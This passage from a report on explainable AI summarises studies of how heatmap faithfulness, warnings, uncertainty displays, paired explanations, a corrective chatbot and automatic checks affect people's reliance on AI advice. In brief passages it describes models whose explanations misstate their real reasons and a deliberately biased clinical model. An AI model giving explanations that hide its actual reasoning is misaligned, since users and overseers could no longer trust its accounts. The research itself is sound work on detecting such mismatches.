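The levelling-off could also be a floor effect. At 70%, people were only 4.4 points above chance, so a further drop of 10 points would have put them well below it. The first two drops were similar in size (6.6 and 8.1 points), which would fit a steady decline that stops near chance. An easier task, on which people still did well at 70%, could help separate the two accounts.

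On either account, a heatmap that is mostly in the right place can be nearly useless for predicting what the AI will do. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them.

### Why perfect explanations often failed

With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted the AI's output for at least 16 of the 20 test curves, while many of the others stayed near chance. With the two least correct kinds of heatmap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

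A perfect heatmap showed people where to look, but they still had to discover that a peak meant one class and a dip the other. Some seem to have noticed only the colours. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 people across the four groups, including six who had seen perfect heatmaps, described only the highlights. Others named something irrelevant, such as the curve's overall trend. The random part of a curve could also hide the peak or dip, so even someone who knew the rule might not have scored 100%. Baer and colleagues could not establish which of these problems mattered most.

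Predicting the AI and describing its rule were partly separate abilities. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. The other 11 may have learned to link certain shapes with certain answers without being able to say how, or to use the heatmap without understanding the AI. With 85% correct heatmaps, 17 people named the right rule, but only eight of them predicted well. Some of the other nine may have known to look for a peak but looked in slightly the wrong place. Forward simulation therefore measures only part of understanding, and the building experiment suggests a similar split between recognising a style and explaining it.

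People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With heatmaps that were 70% and 55% correct, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups could hardly predict what the AI would do. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their own accuracy when the heatmaps were perfect (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly hardly at all when they were not. A developer who asks users whether an explanation helped them understand may therefore not discover that it is wrong.

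### What a higher faithfulness score means for users

Developers often choose between explanation methods by their faithfulness scores, assuming that a higher score means better understanding. Baer and colleagues' results support this assumption for large differences, such as 100% versus 70%. They do not show whether smaller differences matter, and the gaps between real methods may often be small.

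Earlier studies compared real heatmap methods and found little connection between the methods' faithfulness scores and people's performance. Baer and colleagues cite a forward simulation experiment with images, in which Colin and colleagues found no clear link between these scores and how well people predicted the model's output. On some sets of images, people did worse with the more faithful explanations. Nguyen and colleagues found no link between faithfulness scores and the accuracy of people and AI working together. These studies could not isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity, and people could often recognise what was in an image without help.

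Baer and colleagues could isolate the effect of wrong explanations because they invented the AI and knew exactly where the highlight belonged. For a real model, developers have to estimate faithfulness, for example with deletion tests. A score of 0.85 on such a test does not mean that 85% of the highlight is in the right place.

Their simulated AI was also always right. A faithful heatmap therefore taught people both how the AI classified curves and how to classify them correctly, so the experiment could not separate the two. For the model that relies on spruce branches, a faithful heatmap would teach people the model's rule but not how to classify correctly. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether people notice when a faithful explanation reveals a bad rule.

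Other automatic scores can be just as poor a guide. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models to write explanations of how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, acted as judges. On two tasks from earlier studies, they rated explanations produced this way above templates written by people. But people who learned from the circuit explanations did no better than people who studied examples on their own. Short explanations by experts did help, though only for learners who started out stronger, and the researchers call these results exploratory. The judges' scores were meant to reflect qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness rather than faithfulness. Even so, the judges gave high ratings to some explanations that made the critical error of ignoring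 the circuit's structure, and the researchers had to reject those by hand.

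## Warning people about wrong explanations and correcting them

In the bird study, mismatched photos helped experts resist wrong advice but also led non-experts to reject correct advice. A flaw in an explanation can therefore be a useful warning or a false alarm. Flaws are useful warnings only if they are much more common with wrong advice than with correct advice.

### When a flaw is a useful warning

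Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time. A person accepts its advice unless she sees a flaw in the explanation. If she sees one, she ignores the AI and decides alone, with 60% accuracy. Write a for the AI's accuracy and h for hers. Let r be the share of right advice that has a flawed explanation, and w the share of wrong advice that has one. Then

accuracy = a × (1 − r) + h × (a × r + (1 − a) × w)

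The first part counts the right advice she accepts, and the second counts the right answers she reaches alone. Here are two versions of the example, each with 100 cases:

| | Flaws rare with right advice | Flaws common with right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice with a flawed explanation | 8 of 80 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Wrong advice with a flawed explanation | 12 of 20 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
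| Right advice she accepts | 72 | 48 |
| Cases she decides alone | 20 | 44 |
| Right answers she reaches alone | 12 | 26.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 74.4% |

If she ignored the explanations and accepted all the advice, she would be right 80% of the time. When explanations for correct advice rarely have flaws, the AI is right in only 8 of the 20 cases with a flawed explanation (40%), so she does better deciding those cases herself. When such flaws are common, the AI is right in 32 of the 44 cases with a flawed explanation (73%), so she would do better to accept its advice despite the flaw.

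In general, deciding alone after seeing a flaw improves accuracy only if

w ÷ r > (a × (1 − h)) ÷ ((1 − a) × h)

The right side here is 0.32 ÷ 0.12, or about 2.7, so flaws must be at least 2.7 times as common with wrong advice as with right advice. If the AI were right 95% of the time, they would have to be almost 13 times as common. A person who has learned to distrust flawed explanations may therefore need to unlearn the habit when they switch to a more accurate model.

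For simplicity, the example assumes that she is 60% accurate in every case. In practice, cases that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. If she is right in 65% of the cases that the AI gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, her average is still 60%, but when right advice rarely comes with a flawed explanation, her accuracy rises to 82% rather than 84%.

The example also assumes that she notices every flaw. If she noticed only half of them, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong, the four-point gain would shrink to two.

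Some real flaws in an explanation are good warnings that the answer is wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports an experiment with a fictional model, Theta, in which only explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions, and people followed those answers less often.

### Explanations that exposed a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations could help clinicians catch a biased model. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and saw their chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or some combination of these.

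Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. The AI scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. For three of the six patients, the researchers used a model with a deliberate bias. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah lists three versions, of which each clinician saw one:

- The model always gave pneumonia a high score if the patient was 80 or older.
- It always gave heart failure a high score if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
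- It always gave COPD a high score if the X-ray had been through a particular image filter.

About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap whenever a score was above 50. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These heatmaps were meant to faithfully explain the model's bad reasoning.

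| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, and this could be due to chance (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse than they did without AI.

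An irrelevant highlight that appears mainly when the model is biased should warn clinicians of the bias, but only if they recognise that the highlight is irrelevant. Jabbour told the university that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlight over the ribs shows where the model found something, but not that it was using bone density as a clue to the patient's age, so a doctor could assume that the model had detected something in the lung behind them. A sentence such as "the model scores pneumonia highly in everyone over 80" might have made the bias harder to miss, but the trial tested only heatmaps.

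People can overlook faults in simpler displays too. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), researchers added noise to a system's estimates of how positive or negative words were. Participants became worse at predicting the system's output but rated it equally predictable.

### Warning people in advance

If people don't notice flaws, designers could warn them before they start. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Participants saw an AI's assessments of 15 photos of skin marks. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a heatmap and a reliability score, which reflected how closely the photo resembled the AI's training data.

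One group learned in advance that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change both the prediction and the explanation. The other four groups weren't warned, but three of them saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both.

The researchers compared people's trust with six measures of the AI's performance. The warning affected ratings of individual predictions on only some of the measures, and mostly in comparison with the group that saw no examples. It had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole. The particular set of 15 photos accounted for about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, while the different introductions added only about 3%.

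A general warning applies equally to good and bad explanations, so it does not help people tell them apart. Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, which may be why their judgement did not improve over the 15 cases. The study measured trust and estimates of accuracy, so it cannot show whether the warning would have changed decisions.

### Showing how uncertain an explanation is

A system could instead mark the particular parts of an explanation that are uncertain. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, did this for LIME's feature scores. LIME multiplies each feature's value by a weight, so an error in a measurement carries over into the score:

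score = weight × (measured value ± error)

If the weight is 2 and the measured value is 3 ± 0.5, the score is 6 ± 1. To estimate this range for a real model, the software generates many versions of the input, varying the values within the margin of error, and calculates the scores for each.

This captures only the uncertainty that comes from measurement, not the randomness that can make two runs of approximate SHAP disagree.

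Wang and colleagues also tried "suppression", which recalculates the explanation with a penalty for relying on uncertain measurements. In a wine-quality example, the score for an uncertain alcohol reading fell from 2.5 to 1.3, while the score for sulphites rose from 0.9 to 1.4. Users could still see the original scores by hovering over the display.

In the main experiment, people decided whether to accept or reject wines, based on five chemical measurements and the AI's estimate of quality. The researchers analysed results from 131 people, who each used two of five versions of the system and judged 15 wines with each. One version gave no explanation. The results for the others were:

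| What participants saw | Right decisions out of 15 | Trust (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores | 12.6 | 1.35 |
| Scores with uncertainty | 12.0 | No significant change |
| Suppressed scores | 13.9 | 1.92 |
| Suppressed scores with uncertainty | 13.6 | 1.87 |

People took about three seconds longer over each wine when the ordinary scores were shown with uncertainty, and their decisions were no better. They trusted the AI more and seemed to decide better with suppressed scores, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the improvement over ordinary scores was significant.

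But the AI's advice was right for every wine, so anything that made people follow it more would have improved their decisions, and a warning could only have made them worse. Wang and colleagues expect suppression to increase trust in wrong predictions as well. By default, suppression hides the uncertainty, which is a sign that the explanation rests on poor data. An experiment that included wrong advice could test whether people use that sign when it is shown.

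Interviews with 12 other people suggest that people may not always use the margin of error as intended. One woman thought that a wine's low level of "vinegar taint" should count in its favour, but the AI had given that level a score of −0.1. When she saw that the margin of error was ±1.0, she explained the mismatch by deciding that the true score could be positive, and raised her estimate of the wine's quality without questioning the AI.

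A separate technique is to explain why the advice is uncertain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that such explanations had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 both with these explanations and with no explanation. People were slightly less confident when the AI gave a lower certainty percentage, so they did take some notice of the number.

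### Pairing explanations

People can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct explanation. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each corrects a likely misreading of the other.

For example, suppose an AI predicts that a man has a high risk of a heart attack. Feature scores show that his cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so he may conclude that lowering it would be enough. A counterfactual shows that the smallest change that would lower the predicted risk is to reduce his blood pressure and exercise more. On its own, the counterfactual might make him think that blood pressure and exercise contributed most, but the feature scores correct that impression.

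To choose a pair, designers first list what an explanation conveys and what people tend to read into it. They then look for a second explanation that fills the gap, perhaps at a different level of detail. It should repeat little of the first but share enough with it for people to connect the two. Xuan and colleagues propose a measure of what the second explanation (Y) adds to the first (X):

information gain = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

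H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, and I(X; Y) is the amount the two explanations share. If the second conveys eight facts and three of them are already in the first, the gain is five. The terms come from information theory, but here designers would estimate them from measures such as the number of features or the length of the explanation. A high score means the second explanation adds something new, but it may not correct the misreading. The paper reports no test on people.

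*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested a related idea and found that listing the merits and demerits of a language model's answer made people less likely to accept a wrong one. The lists were most useful to people who knew something about the problem but were not sure they could solve it. A short summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful kind of explanation for people unsure of their ability. The demerits give people a reason to doubt the advice itself, whereas Xuan and colleagues' pairs are meant to prevent misunderstanding. If the model is wrong, both explanations in a pair may accurately describe its mistaken reasoning.

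### The Explanation Navigator

Putting explanations side by side may not be enough to prevent misreadings. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI's score for a credit card application. They saw feature scores, a counterfactual and a set of curves showing how the AI's score would change if one fact about the applicant changed and the others stayed the same.

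The researchers asked four questions about each explanation, such as which features had mattered most, but no single explanation contained all the answers. People usually understood what an explanation showed, but when it didn't contain the answer, they often guessed instead of recognising that the information was missing. All nine people judged which features had mattered most by the size or shape of the curves, although the curves cannot show this.

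The participants then saw a dashboard with all three explanations, which together contained every answer. But many people kept relying on a favourite explanation and either ignored the others or treated them as confirmation. A chatbot that answered questions with the appropriate explanation did not reliably correct the mistakes either, because it never told people what was wrong with their original interpretation.

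The researchers then built a chatbot, called the Explanation Navigator, to do this. If someone looking at the curves asks which feature mattered most, it works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the person wants to know.
2. It checks a list of what the curves can and cannot show.
3. It tells the person that the curves show how the score would change, not how much each feature contributed to the present score.
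4. It provides the feature scores, which can answer the question.

A language model handles the conversation, but separate software calculates the explanations, which reduces the risk that the chatbot will invent them.

In an online study, 316 people saw either feature scores or a curve. Some had only the explanation, others also used a limited chatbot that stopped after the third step, and the rest used the full Navigator. Then, without the chatbot, they all answered ten questions about new applicants. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

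| | Explanation only | Limited chatbot | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised unanswerable questions, feature scores | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Recognised unanswerable questions, curve | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answered other questions correctly, feature scores | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

These are large gains. People who had used a chatbot had often read that an explanation could not answer their question, so they may have become more willing to choose "cannot tell". But they did not get worse at the answerable questions, so they were not choosing it indiscriminately. They took the test right after practising, and the study did not check whether they remembered the lesson later.

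The study had no dashboard group, so the evidence that dashboards fall short comes only from the nine interviews, which took place before the Navigator existed. The study also tested how well people understood explanations, not whether they could tell right advice from wrong.

The Navigator assumes that the explanations are correct. If the feature scores attribute a prediction to the wrong feature, the Navigator will accurately describe what such scores can show but won't correct the error. It could still help indirectly by preventing false alarms. One interviewee was confused when the ranking of features for one applicant differed from the ranking for all applicants, although both can be right. Someone who mistakes such a difference for a flaw may reject good advice. If the Navigator cleared up these misunderstandings, the flaws that people still noticed would be more reliable signs of a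 real problem.

### Checking explanations automatically

Software can look for flaws that people miss. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two checks for AI systems that answer questions about images. The checks are meant to help people who cannot see the image, such as blind users.

In one example, the AI has to judge the time of day from a photo of a building with a clock. It answers "noon", but the right answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions shadows that suggest the sun is at its highest. It also mentions the clock, but not the time on it.

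The first check, called visual fidelity, looks for false details. A language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a clock, and a second model answers them from the image:

visual fidelity = details confirmed ÷ details checked

If the second model confirms the clock but not the shadows, the score is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5.

The second check, called contrastiveness, tests whether the explanation supports the AI's answer more strongly than the alternatives. Software hides any mention of the possible answers, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one:

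contrastiveness = support for the AI's answer ÷ total support for all the answers

In the example, support is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and 0.01 for morning, with almost none for dawn. The score is therefore 0.98 ÷ 1.71, or 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives an overall quality score of about 0.29.

These scores are useful only if they tend to be higher for right advice than for wrong. He and colleagues measured the difference between the two averages for three AI models on three sets of questions:

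| Questions | Average difference, three models | Difference for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos that require general knowledge | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Photos taken by blind and low-vision people | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| Problems from many academic subjects | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On photos taken by blind and low-vision people, GPT-4o's explanations scored slightly higher when its answers were wrong, though this could be due to chance. The check may therefore be least reliable for some of the people it is meant to help. The questions about these photos had no fixed list of answers, so a language model had to make up the alternatives, which may partly explain the result. GPT-4o also did much of the checking, so it could miss its own mistakes.

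He and colleagues then asked people who could not see the images to judge whether the AI's answers were right. Showing the overall score with the explanation improved their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and reduced how often they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. This method leaves the flawed explanation in place and makes the flaw easier to notice. It works as long as low scores are much more common with wrong advice than with correct advice.

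Neither check can establish whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose a model turned down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation gave the applicant's high debt as the reason. If the applicant really did have a high debt, the explanation would pass checks of this kind. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a method that could catch the mismatch by estimating which concepts in a question most affected a language model's answer, then comparing them with the concepts mentioned in its explanation.

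### When a filter removes a warning

Developers could also use a check to delete flawed explanations before anyone sees them. In the invented example, a perfect check would leave the person with no flaws to notice, so she would accept all the advice and be right 80% of the time. This would raise her accuracy from 74.4% if flaws were common with right advice, but lower it from 84% if they were rare with right advice.

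In the bird study, the answer "Orange-crowned Warbler" appeared beside photos of Tennessee Warblers, which were an expert's best clue that the answer was wrong. A filter that required explanations to agree with the advice would have removed those photos.

Leaving a conflict visible does not guarantee that people will use it, though. In the used-car experiment, when the separate verdicts disagreed, people behaved much the same with or without them. A system could instead delete the explanation and tell the user that it failed a check, which would still warn her without showing her anything false.

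Another option is to withhold the advice whenever its explanation fails the check. The person would then decide those cases alone, as in the invented example, but would no longer have to notice the flaw herself. If explanations for correct advice were often flawed, her accuracy would still fall to 74.4%.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a more favourable version, in which the system withheld only wrong predictions. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time when it withheld them and 55% of the time when it showed them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But withholding predictions also increased false negatives (missed treatments that the patient needed), though only among clinicians who had not used AI before. Some of them may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.
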